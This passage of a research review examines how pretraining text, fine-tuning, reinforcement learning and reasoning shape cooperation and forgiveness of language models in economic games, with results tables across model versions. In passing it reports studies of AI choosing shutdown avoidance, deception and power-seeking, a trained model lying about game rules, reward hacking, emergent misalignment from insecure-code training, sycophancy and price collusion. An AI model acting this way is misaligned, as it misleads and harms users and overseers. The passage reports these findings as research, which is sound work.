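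In Liu and colleagues' direct comparisons of small models, the fine-tuned models cooperated less on average than their base models. This does not support the strong view that assistant training generally makes models more willing to accept a loss to help a partner. However, the published averages can't rule out that training made the models more forgiving at the moment of betrayal but less cooperative elsewhere.

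### Experiments that change the text

A better test is to change the pretraining text and then give every model the same assistant training. Tice, Radmard and colleagues did this in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026). They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens, varying only the text about AI systems. In two versions, about 1% of the text was synthetic documents, such as news articles and stories, in which an AI faces a difficult situation. The AI behaves badly in one version and well in the other.

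The models then answered 4,174 two-option questions about what an AI assistant would do. The bad option usually gave the AI some advantage, such as avoiding shutdown. Only one of the two sets of questions matched situations in the synthetic documents. The table shows how often the base models chose the bad option.

| Text about AI in pretraining | Matching questions | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
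| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

All four models then went through the same SFT and DPO, but this did not erase the effect of their earlier training text. On the matching questions, with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text chose the bad option 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on text about well-behaved AI.

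The base model trained on the documents about badly behaved AI did slightly worse than the ordinary one, but after SFT and DPO it did better. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model that has seen clear examples of bad behaviour may be easier to train away from it. So the amount of revenge in the pretraining text may be a poor guide to how vengeful the chat model will be.

The effect might have been smaller with other assistant training. The safety examples in SFT and DPO mostly concerned dangerous or toxic requests, not the deception and power-seeking in the questions, so they did little to train the measured behaviour directly. Tice and colleagues also trained each version only once, leaving some uncertainty about how much the results would vary. Each question involved a single choice, with no partner to respond to.

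The added documents describe AI systems, not people. If the same mechanism applies to forgiveness, text about how AI assistants respond to mistreatment could affect how forgiving a model is more than the much larger amount of text about human quarrels. That would fit the earlier concern that the training data of recent base models already includes many conversations with patient chatbots.

Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, changed what a model reads about the people it deals with. They further trained separate copies of Qwen3-32B, which had already been through post-training, on different versions of synthetic articles, reports and forum threads about the same 1,625 uses of AI. In one version most users wanted to help others, and in another most wanted to exploit them.

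The copies then played a trust game. A player starts with $10 and decides how much to send to another player. The amount triples, and the other player may return some of it. Before deciding, each copy could see how the other player had treated earlier participants.

| Record of the other player | Sent after reading about helpful users | Sent after reading about exploitative users |
|---|---|---|
| Person, ten fair exchanges | $8.60 | $7.30 |
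| Person, three exploitative exchanges | $0 | $0 |
| Person, ten exploitative exchanges | $4.30 | $0.08 |
| Random device, ten exploitative exchanges | $5.40 | $7.20 |

The training text made little difference when the other person's record was good, and none after three exploitative exchanges. After ten exploitative exchanges, the model trained on text about helpful users sent the other person almost half its money. The other model sent the person almost nothing but sent most of its money to a random device with the same record, so its reluctance to send money was specific to people.

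The $4.30 may not reflect forgiveness, since it is odd for a model to trust someone more after ten exploitative exchanges than after three. Llama 2 also went back to cooperating with a constant defector when its prompt contained a long history. Fontana and colleagues suspected that it had trouble using the full record, which could also be true here. Kumar and colleagues found a similar difference in trust when they repeated the work with OLMo-3.1-32B. The version trained on text about helpful users sent an unfamiliar person $3.40, while the version trained on text about exploitative users sent $1.10. The results for the random device were only partly replicated, since both versions sent it more than they sent a person with the same exploitative record, and the version trained on helpful users still sent more than the other.

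In these trust games, the model played with a stranger and had at most information about how that player had treated others. It made only one decision, so there was no earlier cooperation to restore.

Kumar and colleagues also ran a repeated game in which five agents shared a resource for up to 12 simulated months. When one of the five had read about exploitative users, all 15 groups exhausted the resource early. When one had read about helpful users instead, 14 of 15 groups lasted the full 12 months. These outcomes measure how long the groups kept cooperating, but not whether an agent resumed cooperating after another had taken too much.

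## Can further training add or remove forgiveness?

Further training can add or remove forgiveness. Researchers have pushed chat models towards cooperation and towards defection with a few thousand practice moves or a few hundred written examples. Because they chose the reward or the examples and compared the same model before and after, a change in play is better evidence that the training caused it than a difference between two released checkpoints would be. However, most of this training aimed at cooperation or points in general rather than forgiveness specifically, and only some of the results report the rounds after a partner's defection separately.

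### Four rewards for the same game

In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained Gemma2-2b-it, a Google chat model with about 2 billion parameters, on a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Mutual cooperation earned each player 3 points and mutual defection 1, while a lone defector got 4 and the exploited partner 0. In the prompt, the researchers called the options action1 and action2, gave both players' moves from the previous round, and asked for the move that would earn the most points. In the main experiments the partner played tit-for-tat. The model trained on only about 5,000 moves, in 1,000 episodes of five each.

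Tennant and colleagues compared four rewards:

- **Own points:** the model's score in the game.
- **Duty:** a penalty of 3 for defecting against a partner who cooperated in the previous round, and nothing otherwise.
- **Total points:** the sum of both players' scores, which stands for utilitarian ethics.
- **Own points and duty:** the model's score minus the same penalty.

Under every rule, the model lost 6 points for an answer that was not one of the two labels. The table shows how much the model's reward for a round changes if it defects instead of cooperating.

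| Reward | Partner cooperated last round | Partner defected last round |
|---|---|---|
| Own points | +1 | +1 |
| Duty | −3 | 0 |
| Total points | −2 | −2 |
| Own points and duty | −2 | +1 |

Rewarding the model for its own points taught it to defect, even though constant defection scores poorly against tit-for-tat. Over five rounds that begin with the partner cooperating, constant defection earns 8 points and constant cooperation earns 15. The model probably learned to defect because the reward for each move counted only that round's points, not the effect of the retaliation that followed.

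Cooperating raises the total-points reward by the same amount whatever the partner did, and the model learned to cooperate almost every time. This is unconditional cooperation rather than forgiveness. The model kept cooperating even in a game where defecting would have been better for both players.

With the combined reward, the model cooperated and defected about equally often over the five training runs, but it learned not to defect against a partner who had just cooperated. This is close to tit-for-tat, the strategy favoured in the last row of the table.

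The duty reward is the same whether the model cooperates or defects after a defection, so according to the earlier formula for preference training, it should leave the odds of forgiving unchanged. Yet during training the model came to prefer cooperation in general. What it learned about one situation apparently spread to another, which can happen because the same parameters produce both responses. In later tests against a random partner, with new names for the options, the model mostly defected after a defection, so the spread was incomplete. Tit-for-tat rarely defects against a cooperative model, so the model may have seen too few defections in training to learn a consistent response.

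Tennant and colleagues also tested whether a model could unlearn selfish play. They rewarded it for its own points for 500 episodes, then switched to the duty or total-points reward for another 500. Cooperation rose again, but at the end of training it was still lower than in models trained on one of those two rewards throughout. In the later tests, the two groups played similarly.

The trained models also played four other two-player games, with the options renamed action3 and action4. Each model responded to its partner's last move in much the same way in all of them. Action3 was the cooperative option, as action1 had been in training, so the models may have carried over a preference for the lower number rather than learned a principle. Tennant and colleagues found that swapping the meanings of action1 and action2 changed the models' behaviour, and concluded that the models could not reason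 about the two labels in reverse. The trained models also tended to repeat their learned pattern in prompts that mentioned a game or another player's move but had no payoffs.

### Training for points

In *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*, Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a model to maximise its payoff in the repeated prisoner's dilemma against a cooperative partner. The model learned to defect. It also became consistently more selfish on three other tests: the dictator game, in which one player divides money and the other has no say; Social Value Orientation, which measures how people weigh their own gains against someone else's; and a questionnaire about narcissistic admiration and rivalry.

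Defection is the best reply to a partner that always cooperates, so the model learned the strategy that the game rewarded. But such a partner never gives the model anything to forgive. The experiment is evidence that selfishness learned in one game can spread beyond that game, and only indirect evidence about how the model responds to betrayal.

Betley, Warncke and colleagues describe a more alarming version of this spread in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. In the original case, models trained to write insecure code went on to give malicious advice and act deceptively. But narrow training does not always have broad effects. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, a forum post, a model learned through reinforcement learning to cheat on the scoring of its tasks, but the cheating generalised very little beyond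 situations where it could easily get a reward. Jiao and colleagues also used reinforcement learning, so the training method alone cannot explain why selfishness spread in their experiment.

Training models to maximise their own score can make them less cooperative, even without a cooperative opponent to exploit. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models to play the prisoner's dilemma against copies of themselves, rewarding each copy for its own score. They called the options A and B and did not name the game. Every model started with a higher average score than mutual defection gives, then drifted towards mutual defection. The same happened in two games about dividing goods.

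### Training for reciprocity

Piche and colleagues could prevent this by changing the learning rule. Ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens a move according to its advantage, meaning how much better the result was for the player than expected. Advantage Alignment, a method first developed for small networks, adds the partner's advantage to the calculation. Leaving out a constant, it strengthens a move according to

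own advantage now + β × partner's advantage now × weighted sum of own earlier advantages

The number β sets the strength of the added term. The term strengthens moves that are good for the partner if the player has been doing well (the sum is positive), and moves that are bad for the partner if the player has been doing badly (the sum is negative).

Recent rounds have more weight in the sum, which leaves room for forgiveness. Suppose the last round has a weight of 0.9 and each earlier round has 0.9 times the weight of the one after it. A betrayal gives the player an advantage of −2, and each later round gives +1. Right after the betrayal, the sum is −1.8. One good round raises it to about −0.7 and a second to about +0.3, so the term favours helping the partner again.

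Piche and colleagues used this method on the chat version of Qwen-2.5-7B. In the prisoner's dilemma, the trained model generally cooperated with itself and with an opponent that always cooperated. Against one that always defected, it cooperated in the first round and then switched to defecting. In self-play it averaged 2.96 points a round over three training runs, compared with 1.0 without the added term.

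The clearest example of forgiveness comes from a game about dividing goods, in which players exchange messages and then each propose how many coins to take. In one published exchange, the partner made a greedy proposal, the model retaliated in round 7, and the model returned to cooperating in round 9 after the partner had done so. Fudenberg and colleagues call this kind of sequence forgiveness, but a single example doesn't show how often the model forgives.

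The trained model was also hard to exploit. When Piche and colleagues trained a new model to score as many points as possible against it, the new model learned to cooperate, because cooperating earned more points. They ran the same kind of training in the coin game against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model, set to low reasoning effort. GPT-OSS-120B was too generous, and the model trained against it learned to exploit it, sometimes by lying about the rules.

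The method is not yet reliable. Two of eight Qwen runs still ended in greedy play. When Piche and colleagues tried it on Olmo3 7B with the same settings, all three runs broke down into malformed text. They trained separately for each game, so their results do not show whether reciprocity learned in one carries over to another. In the two games about dividing goods, the trained models also took some advantage of partners who always cooperated.

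Changing the training partners may be an alternative to changing the learning rule. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) reports that ordinary reinforcement learning led to cooperation when sequence models, which predict the next item from a history, trained against a diverse set of partners. Such a model learns to adapt to its partner during a game, which also lets the partner extort concessions from it. When both players can extort each other, the pressure they put on each other leads them to cooperate. Piche and colleagues added some variety by also training their models against earlier versions of the same models, but without the added term the models still became greedy in every run, possibly because the earlier versions were too similar to each other.

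### Training on worked examples

Supervised fine-tuning can also change how a model plays. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, fine-tuned two versions of GPT-4o, each on 400 worked examples of a prisoner's dilemma in which the second player sees the first player's move before replying. The examples for one version show how to calculate the best choice for a player who cares only about its own points, while those for the other use a player who gives equal weight to its own points and to what it would earn if everybody followed the same rule.

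The table shows how often the second player cooperated, averaged over six sets of payoffs. The figures for people come from an earlier experiment with 112 participants.

| Player | After the first player cooperated | After the first player defected |
|---|---|---|
| People | 31% | 6% |
| GPT-4o before training | 98% | 2% |
| Self-interested version | 0% | 0% |
| Moral version | 89% | 6% |

After training on the self-interested examples, GPT-4o stopped cooperating with a cooperative partner entirely, but neither set of examples much changed how it responded to a defector. The game ends after the second move, so cooperating with a defector can't lead to later cooperation, and none of these players had a practical reason to do it.

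The moral version's 6% comes entirely from one set of payoffs, where it cooperated 38% of the time after a defection and 32% after cooperation. With those payoffs, two players earn 100 points in total if only one cooperates and 90 if both do. A player who asks what would happen if everybody followed the same rule therefore has a reason to defect against a cooperator and cooperate with a defector. The model's apparent forgiveness follows from these totals.

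The training only partly carried over to other games. In a trust game, where keeping all the money is the selfish choice, the self-interested version still returned some of it 55% of the time, compared with 95% for the original GPT-4o and 88% for the moral version. In a simulated market with two sellers, the original GPT-4o set the highest prices when the prompt hinted at collusion, and the moral version set the lowest. A habit of cooperating can therefore hurt people outside the game, such as the customers in this market.

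In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to train a model to reason about the long term. The title refers to the fall in cooperation when models can see more past rounds. They suspected that long records draw a model's attention away from the future, so they collected written reasoning from a public-goods game and kept the texts that focused on long-term consequences. They used these texts to train an adapter, a small set of added parameters, for Mistral-7B. Copies of the model played four games against each other before and after this training.

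| Game | 2 visible rounds: before | After | 80 visible rounds: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 97% | 100% | 85% | 100% |
| Public goods | 75% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Traveler's dilemma | 25% | 71% | 17% | 96% |
| Trust | 38% | 92% | 35% | 100% |

With 80 visible rounds, cooperation rose by 14.7 to 79.3 percentage points. The adapter was trained only on the public-goods game, so the improvement carried over to three other games. The paper calls the model without the adapter "base", which here means only that it has not had this extra training.

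Liu and colleagues interpret this as evidence that forward-looking reasoning protects cooperation. But although the texts were selected only for their style of reasoning, 98% of them ended in a cooperative choice, so the model may have simply learned to cooperate rather than to look ahead. Liu and colleagues point out that the cooperative options had different labels in the other games, which makes it unlikely that the model memorised a label. It could still have learned a general rule such as "choose what is good for the group", which would carry over to those games just as well.

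The trust game is a reason to prefer the simpler explanation. Before training, the model's cooperation there was 38% with a two-round record and 35% with an 80-round record, so there was almost no memory problem to fix. The adapter still raised cooperation by 54 percentage points with the short record and 65 with the long one. The study does not report a direct comparison with an adapter trained on cooperative texts without the talk of the future.

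It also provides little evidence about forgiveness, because the copies rarely defected after training, except in the traveler's dilemma. In that game, with 5, 20 or 40 visible rounds, cooperation broke down in one or two of the eight runs as the copies repeatedly undercut each other. If the model had learned to look ahead, that did not reliably restore cooperation.

### Steering without training

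Researchers can also change a model's behaviour without training it, by adding a fixed pattern to its internal activity while it writes. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) derives such a pattern from a description of forgiveness. When the pattern was added, a GPT model rated the answers as more forgiving in every game tested, including a repeated prisoner's dilemma and a trust game with an earlier betrayal. The model evidently already had something like forgiveness that the pattern could amplify. Subtracting the pattern did not consistently make the answers less forgiving. Forgiveness ratings fell sharply in the trust games, barely changed when the model was choosing a partner, and rose in some versions of the prisoner's dilemma.

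### Why this does not settle the effect of preference data

Most of these experiments trained models on moves in a game, not on ordinary preference data. Tennant and colleagues chose explicit rewards partly because preference data leave the underlying values implicit. Their four rewards still suggest what different judges might teach a model. If judges prefer the cooperative answer whatever the partner did, their preferences would act like the total-points reward and produce an unconditional cooperator. Judges who object only to betraying a cooperative partner would act like the duty reward, which doesn't teach the model how to respond to a defection. We don't know which of these two kinds of judgment ordinary preference data resemble more.

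The preference data could affect how a model plays even if they never mention a game. The duty reward affected a response it did not score, and Jiao and colleagues' training changed a model's answers on tests that were not part of the training. Preferences about tone or patience in conversation might influence play in the same way. The direction of the effect would then be harder to predict, because it would depend on how the model generalises as well as on what the judges prefer.

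Sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, is a related trait that shows why preference training shouldn't be credited with every agreeable habit of a chat model. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) tracks sycophancy through the training of SmolLM3, an open model with 3 billion parameters. One measure is how often the model validates people whom readers of an online forum had judged to be in the wrong.

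| Checkpoint | Validation score |
|---|---|
| Base | 14 |
| After additional pretraining | 5 |
| After SFT | 62 |
| After preference fine-tuning | 52 |
| Final | 53 |

Most of the increase came with SFT, and the score fell after preference fine-tuning. On a different set of prompts, acceptance of the user's framing rose from 74 to 82 after preference fine-tuning. The base model's figure is uncertain because only about a third of its answers were usable. Sycophancy towards a user differs from forgiveness towards a player, but most of the drop in average cooperation also came with SFT in the seven lineages that Liu and colleagues studied.

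## Does forgiveness hold from one model version to the next?

Forgiveness often changes from one model version to the next, but not in a consistent direction. In a comparison of 25 models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated after 11% of its partners' defections. Its successor, Gemini 3 Flash, did so after 0.3%, although it cooperated twice as often overall. Anthropic's Opus models hardly changed between versions. New versions can differ in pretraining, assistant training and reasoning at once, so these comparisons don't show which change made a model more or less forgiving.

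### Twenty-five models in the same games

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, by Felipe Affonso, covers chat models from seven companies in 38 games. Ten of the games measure cooperation, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma and three public-goods games. The prompt gave the rules, the number of rounds (usually ten) and the full history. Affonso labeled the options with neutral letters and shuffled their order every round, so a preference for one label or position can't explain the results.

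Average cooperation across all ten cooperation games ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, a small OpenAI model, to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Affonso's main figure incorrectly presents these averages as rates for the prisoner's dilemma.

The models did not all face the same partners. Sixteen mostly small, cheap models played each other, copies of themselves and scripted partners, five times in each combination. Nine larger models played only scripted partners, once each. This affects comparisons between small and large models. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, cooperated 40% of the time, and Affonso suggests that Anthropic's training makes its more capable models more cooperative. But Haiku's partners defected in half of the rounds to which it responded, compared with 28% for Opus 4.6. With the same responses and the partners' moves that Opus saw, Haiku would have cooperated in about 51% of rounds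 after the first instead of 37%, which closes almost half the gap. (This is a rough estimate, because many partners were reacting to the model's own moves.)

### Changes within each series

It is safer to compare versions of similar size that faced the same kinds of partner. The last column below measures forgiveness.

| Series | Version | Cooperation overall | After partner cooperated | After partner defected |
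|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Mini | GPT-4o Mini | 50.3% | 67.2% | 18.3% |
| | GPT-4.1 Mini | 38.5% | 62.9% | 5.6% |
| | GPT-5 Mini | 6.3% | 10.5% | 2.8% |
| OpenAI, Nano | GPT-4.1 Nano | 15.1% | 35.0% | 5.9% |
| | GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | 2.1% | 1.0% |
| OpenAI, larger | GPT-4.1 | 53.7% | 72.2% | 1.5% |
| | GPT-5.3 | 23.0% | 34.0% | 1.8% |
| | GPT-5.4 | 48.4% | 64.8% | 4.8% |
| Google, Flash | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.3% | 12.5% | 6.1% |
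| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.5% | 54.0% | 11.1% |
| | Gemini 3 Flash | 56.8% | 83.6% | 0.3% |
| Google, Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2% | 77.5% | 2.8% |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.7% | 62.8% | 0.4% |
| Anthropic, Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.0% | 88.7% | 8.8% |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.9% | 91.7% | 4.1% |
| Anthropic, Opus | Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.4% | 90.4% | 4.1% |
| | Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% | 92.8% | 4.5% |

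The Flash series is the clearest evidence that cooperation can rise from one version to the next while forgiveness falls. Gemini 3 Flash cooperated far more than its predecessor with partners who had just cooperated, but it cooperated after only about six of 1,875 defections. The overall cooperation rate alone would have suggested that the series was becoming kinder.

Both rates fell in OpenAI's Mini series. GPT-5 Mini's forgiveness rate was 2.8%, but the model also rarely cooperated with partners who had just cooperated, so the low rate does not show a particular reluctance to forgive.

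Affonso describes a steady decline in cooperation at OpenAI and a steady rise at Google, but both trends depend on which models are included. The OpenAI decline starts with a Mini model and ends with a Nano one. Among the larger OpenAI models, cooperation fell by more than half and then recovered most of the loss. At Google, the newest Pro model cooperated about 20 percentage points less than the previous one. Defection rises from 50% to 94% between GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5 Mini, which is slightly less than double. Affonso warns that a company making this upgrade would get a model that defects 33 times as often, but that figure is the ratio between the cooperation rates of GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5 Nano.

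The forgiveness figures for the larger models rest on few cases. Opus 4.5 cooperated after about 7 of 172 defections and Opus 4.6 after 8 of 179. These rates are similar, but with so few cases they don't rule out a moderate change. Sonnet's rate halved, but the number of cases fell only from 20 to 9, a drop close to what chance could produce.

The measure also pools very different situations. Some scripted partners always defect, and refusing to cooperate with them in round 9 is little evidence of a grudge. The published rate does not separate these rounds from those that follow a single defection by an otherwise cooperative partner. It also does not distinguish cooperating without retaliating from returning to cooperation after retaliating. Affonso's example answer from Opus 4.6 shows it cooperating right after its partner defected, but the model did this after fewer than one in twenty defections.

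Two of the small models also played in Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournaments, where GPT-4o-mini again forgave more often than Gemini 2.5 Flash. The gap between Claude 3 Haiku's forgiveness rate of 63% in those tournaments and Claude Haiku 4.5's 5% here doesn't establish that Haiku models became much less forgiving. Claude 3 Haiku played mostly other language models, and its rate covers only rounds in which it had itself been cooperating.

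### The last round

The models knew which round was the last, so their final move shows whether they cooperated when their partner could no longer respond. Affonso distinguishes three patterns: some models mostly keep cooperating, some cooperate until the last round and then defect, and some defect throughout.

| Model | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 56% | 57% |
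| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 59% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 61% | 32% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% | 54% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63% | 30% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | 47% | 2% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2% | 1% | 1% |

People typically cooperate 10% to 20% of the time in the last round of such games. Affonso suggests that cooperation may be a goal in itself for the Claude models, but accepts that they may not reason backwards from the end. The Gemini 3 models behave more like players who cooperate for the sake of later rounds. They also rarely forgive, so apart from their planned defection at the end, they play like someone following grim trigger.

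Overall cooperation differs by 2 percentage points between Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6, but Sonnet 4.5 cooperated in 32% of final rounds and Sonnet 4.6 in 59%. The final-round figures don't separate partners who had just defected from those who had cooperated, so we can't tell from them whether Sonnet became more forgiving at the end or only less inclined to exploit a cooperative partner.

### Does the company matter more than the version?

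The provider accounts for only about 36% of the variance in cooperation among the 20 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and the rest lies between models from the same company. This casts doubt on Affonso's conclusion that the provider matters most, although the company averages appear to support it. The average model from Anthropic cooperated 60% of the time, compared with 35% for Google and 30% for OpenAI. Anthropic's lead comes from its four larger models, which faced only scripted partners. Its small model cooperated about 40% of the time with or without extended thinking, well within the range for small models from OpenAI (1.5% to 50%) and Google (8% to 57%).

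Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, also finds that the provider matters more than the generation. He repeated an experiment by Willis and colleagues in which models write whole strategies instead of choosing each move. Each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, then turned them into computer programs. Each simulated population started with 12 players, four of each attitude. Successful players multiplied until one attitude had taken over.

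The newer models' results resembled their predecessors'. With the standard prompt, aggressive players took over in 4% of runs for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. They took over in 14% of runs for GPT-4o and 2% for GPT-5.4 Mini, which Zúñiga Bolívar treats as GPT-4o's successor.

Forgiveness should matter more when the simulation reverses 10% of moves at random, because unforgiving strategies then get stuck in retaliation. These errors reduced the share of runs won by cooperative players by an average of 13 percentage points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 6 for Sonnet 4.6. The newer model may write more forgiving strategies, but the difference is not statistically significant. The experiment also shows how well a model can write a cooperative strategy on request, not whether it would choose to play one. GPT-5.4 Mini was the most cooperative of the four new models in this experiment,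 although GPT-5 Mini was among the least cooperative in Affonso's games.

### A widening gap between base and chat models

*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* compares base and chat models from four generations of Alibaba's Qwen family. It too measures how well each model predicts people's responses, not how the model itself plays.

The gap is again Cohen's d, averaged across experiments. If the prediction errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 and the chat model's average error is 0.08 higher, d is 0.16. If both models' errors follow bell curves with the same spread, d can also be converted into the probability that a random error from the chat model is larger than a random error from the other model. With no gap, that probability is 50%.

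| Generation | Average d | Chance that the chat model's error is larger |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 | 0.02 | 50.6% |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.04 | 51.1% |
| Qwen3 | 0.13 | 53.7% |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.16 | 54.5% |

The gap between chat models and their base models in predicting people is eight times as large in Qwen3.5 as in Qwen2, but still small. Base models became better at predicting people over the same generations, so the wider gap doesn't necessarily mean that newer chat models predict people worse than older ones did. They may have improved more slowly than their base models.

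If forgiveness followed the same pattern, recent chat models would be weaker evidence of how their base models behave than older chat models were. But few of the experiments are economic games, so the series supports only the general point that base and chat models can change at different rates.

### Reasoning models complicate the comparison

Developers train many recent models to write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) uses this difference to divide the models in its 20-round prisoner's dilemma into two generations. It compares GPT-4o, Gemini 2 Flash and Claude 3.5 with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude 4.6. The paper acknowledges that the two groups also differ in training data, RLHF, scale and safety tuning.

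Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, tried to reduce this problem by pairing models from the same company that were released close together. They ran each model 100 times in several one-shot games. In the figures, the result without reasoning comes first and the result with reasoning second.

| Pair | Cooperation, prisoner's dilemma | Cooperation, public goods | Share given, dictator game |
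|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 95% → 16% | 96% → 20% | 50% → 42% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 96% → 3% | 100% → 2% | 47% → 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 3% → 0% | 23% → 0% | 49% → 28% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet → extended thinking | 100% → 96% | 99% → 93% | 41% → 32% |

The prompts always listed the cooperative choice first and called it Option A. Gemini 2.0 Flash chose Option A at least 96% of the time in these two games and in two others where Option A meant punishing somebody. In Affonso's games, with shuffled letters, it cooperated in only 13% of first rounds. Its near-perfect cooperation here may therefore partly reflect a preference for Option A. Reasoning models gave less in all four pairs in the dictator game, which has no labelled options, so the general direction does not depend on the labels.

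Reasoning also affected how models treated a player who had behaved badly. In one game, the model learned that it had given points to a partner who gave nothing back, and it could give up 6 points to take 30 from that partner. GPT-4o did so in 13% of trials and o1 in 4%. When the victim was another player, GPT-4o punished the offender in 98% of trials and o1 in 59%. DeepSeek's and Anthropic's reasoning models punished less in the first case but more in the second. o1's lower punishment rates are not evidence of forgiveness, because these games end after the punishment decision. A player who cares only about its own points would never give any up to punish, and there is no later round in which to cooperate again.

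Li and Shirado assume that paired models share most of their training, which is uncertain for GPT-4o and o1. In a separate test, they kept the model the same and changed only how it answered. GPT-4o cooperated 96% of the time in the public-goods game when it answered directly, but 33% of the time when it first worked through 15 steps. Asking it to reconsider its first answer cut cooperation by 58%. Prompting a model to reason can therefore reduce cooperation without any new training.

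In ten-round public-goods games, GPT-4o cooperated less over time when its group included the reasoning model o1, while o1 cooperated more when it played with GPT-4o. Groups of four GPT-4o players averaged 3,932 points, and groups of four o1 players averaged 740. These group results do not show whether either model resumed cooperating after a particular defection.

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, found more free-riding among reasoning models in a longer game. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. In each round, they chose whether to join a group that allowed rewards and punishments, then decided how many of their 20 tokens to contribute. Players who contributed 5 or fewer counted as free riders.

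| Model | Average contribution | Free riders |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 30% |

The o3-mini rows show one model at three reasoning settings. Average contributions were higher with more reasoning, the opposite of what the paper's title suggests, although free-riding was also most common at the highest setting. The difference between o1 and GPT-4o may therefore come from something other than the amount of reasoning. Cooperation also depends on the game, since Llama-3.3-70B contributed almost everything here but cooperated only 20% of the time in Affonso's games.

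Affonso also compared three pairs of models with and without extended thinking, and he reports how often they cooperated after a defection:

| Pair | Cooperation overall | After partner defected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 → with thinking | 39.8% → 39.3% | 5.1% → 3.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash → with thinking | 28.5% → 26.5% | 11.1% → 6.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 → R1 | 31.0% → 36.6% | 8.8% → 22.8% |

Extended thinking made little difference to overall cooperation in the Claude and Gemini pairs, and both models forgave somewhat less with it. R1 cooperated after defections more than twice as often as V3, but slightly less often after cooperation, so its moves depended less on what its partner had done. The collapse in cooperation that Li and Shirado found in one-shot games does not appear here. This may be because cooperating can raise a player's own score when a game repeats. It may also be because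 the models without extended thinking still wrote some visible reasoning before each move, which made the two conditions more alike.

### Separating the causes of a version difference

At least four things can change between two versions of a chat model, and each could affect forgiveness. Outside researchers can test only some of them if the company doesn't release its base models.

| Change | Possible effect on forgiveness | Can outsiders isolate it in a closed model? |
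|---|---|---|
| New base model | Different text or a larger network changes how likely forgiveness is before assistant training | No |
| New example answers or preference data | Training rewards patience, strict reciprocity or self-interest differently | No |
| Reasoning training | The model calculates payoffs or plans ahead before choosing | Partly |
| New default prompt | Hidden instructions change the role the model plays | Yes, if they can supply their own prompt |

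Outsiders can only partly isolate the effect of reasoning. Switching off extended thinking doesn't undo the reasoning training, which may have changed the model's direct answers too. Comparing responses with extended thinking on and off measures only the effect of thinking before answering, so measuring the effect of the training requires a checkpoint from before it.

The default prompt is easier to study. Affonso used no hidden instructions, so they can't explain the differences he found between versions. But his results may not match what people see in a chat app, where the company adds its own instructions. Versions can also differ in how they respond to prompts. The three GPT-3.5 versions that Phelps and Russell tested behaved similarly under neutral instructions but differed when given a role.

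Model size also complicates comparisons between versions, because companies often sell several sizes under one version number. *LLMs play prisoner’s Dilemma*, a forum post about a benchmark of more than 100 models, reports that larger models in the same series defect less. This finding still needs confirmation, but it is a good reason not to compare a Mini model from one generation with a Nano model from the next.

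Comparing two closed chat models can't show how much of a change in forgiveness came from their base models. In the formula given earlier, preference training multiplies the base model's odds of forgiving by some factor. The chat models' odds were about 0.125 (11.1 to 88.9) for Gemini 2.5 Flash and about 0.003 for Gemini 3 Flash, a roughly 40-fold drop. The new base model's odds may have been 40 times lower, with the training factor unchanged. Or the base models may have had the same odds, with the training factor 40 times smaller. The new base model's odds could even have been ten times higher, if the training factor fell 400-fold. All three cases produce the same odds in the chat models, so more games with those models would not tell the cases apart.

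Releasing both base models would let researchers measure how inclined each was to forgive before assistant training. They would also have to apply the same assistant training to both, as Tice and colleagues did with their differently pretrained models, to learn how much of the remaining difference came from new preference data and how much from the old data working differently on a new base model. Researchers can do this with open models, and in lineages such as Nemotron-Cascade they can also compare checkpoints from before and after later stages of reinforcement learning.

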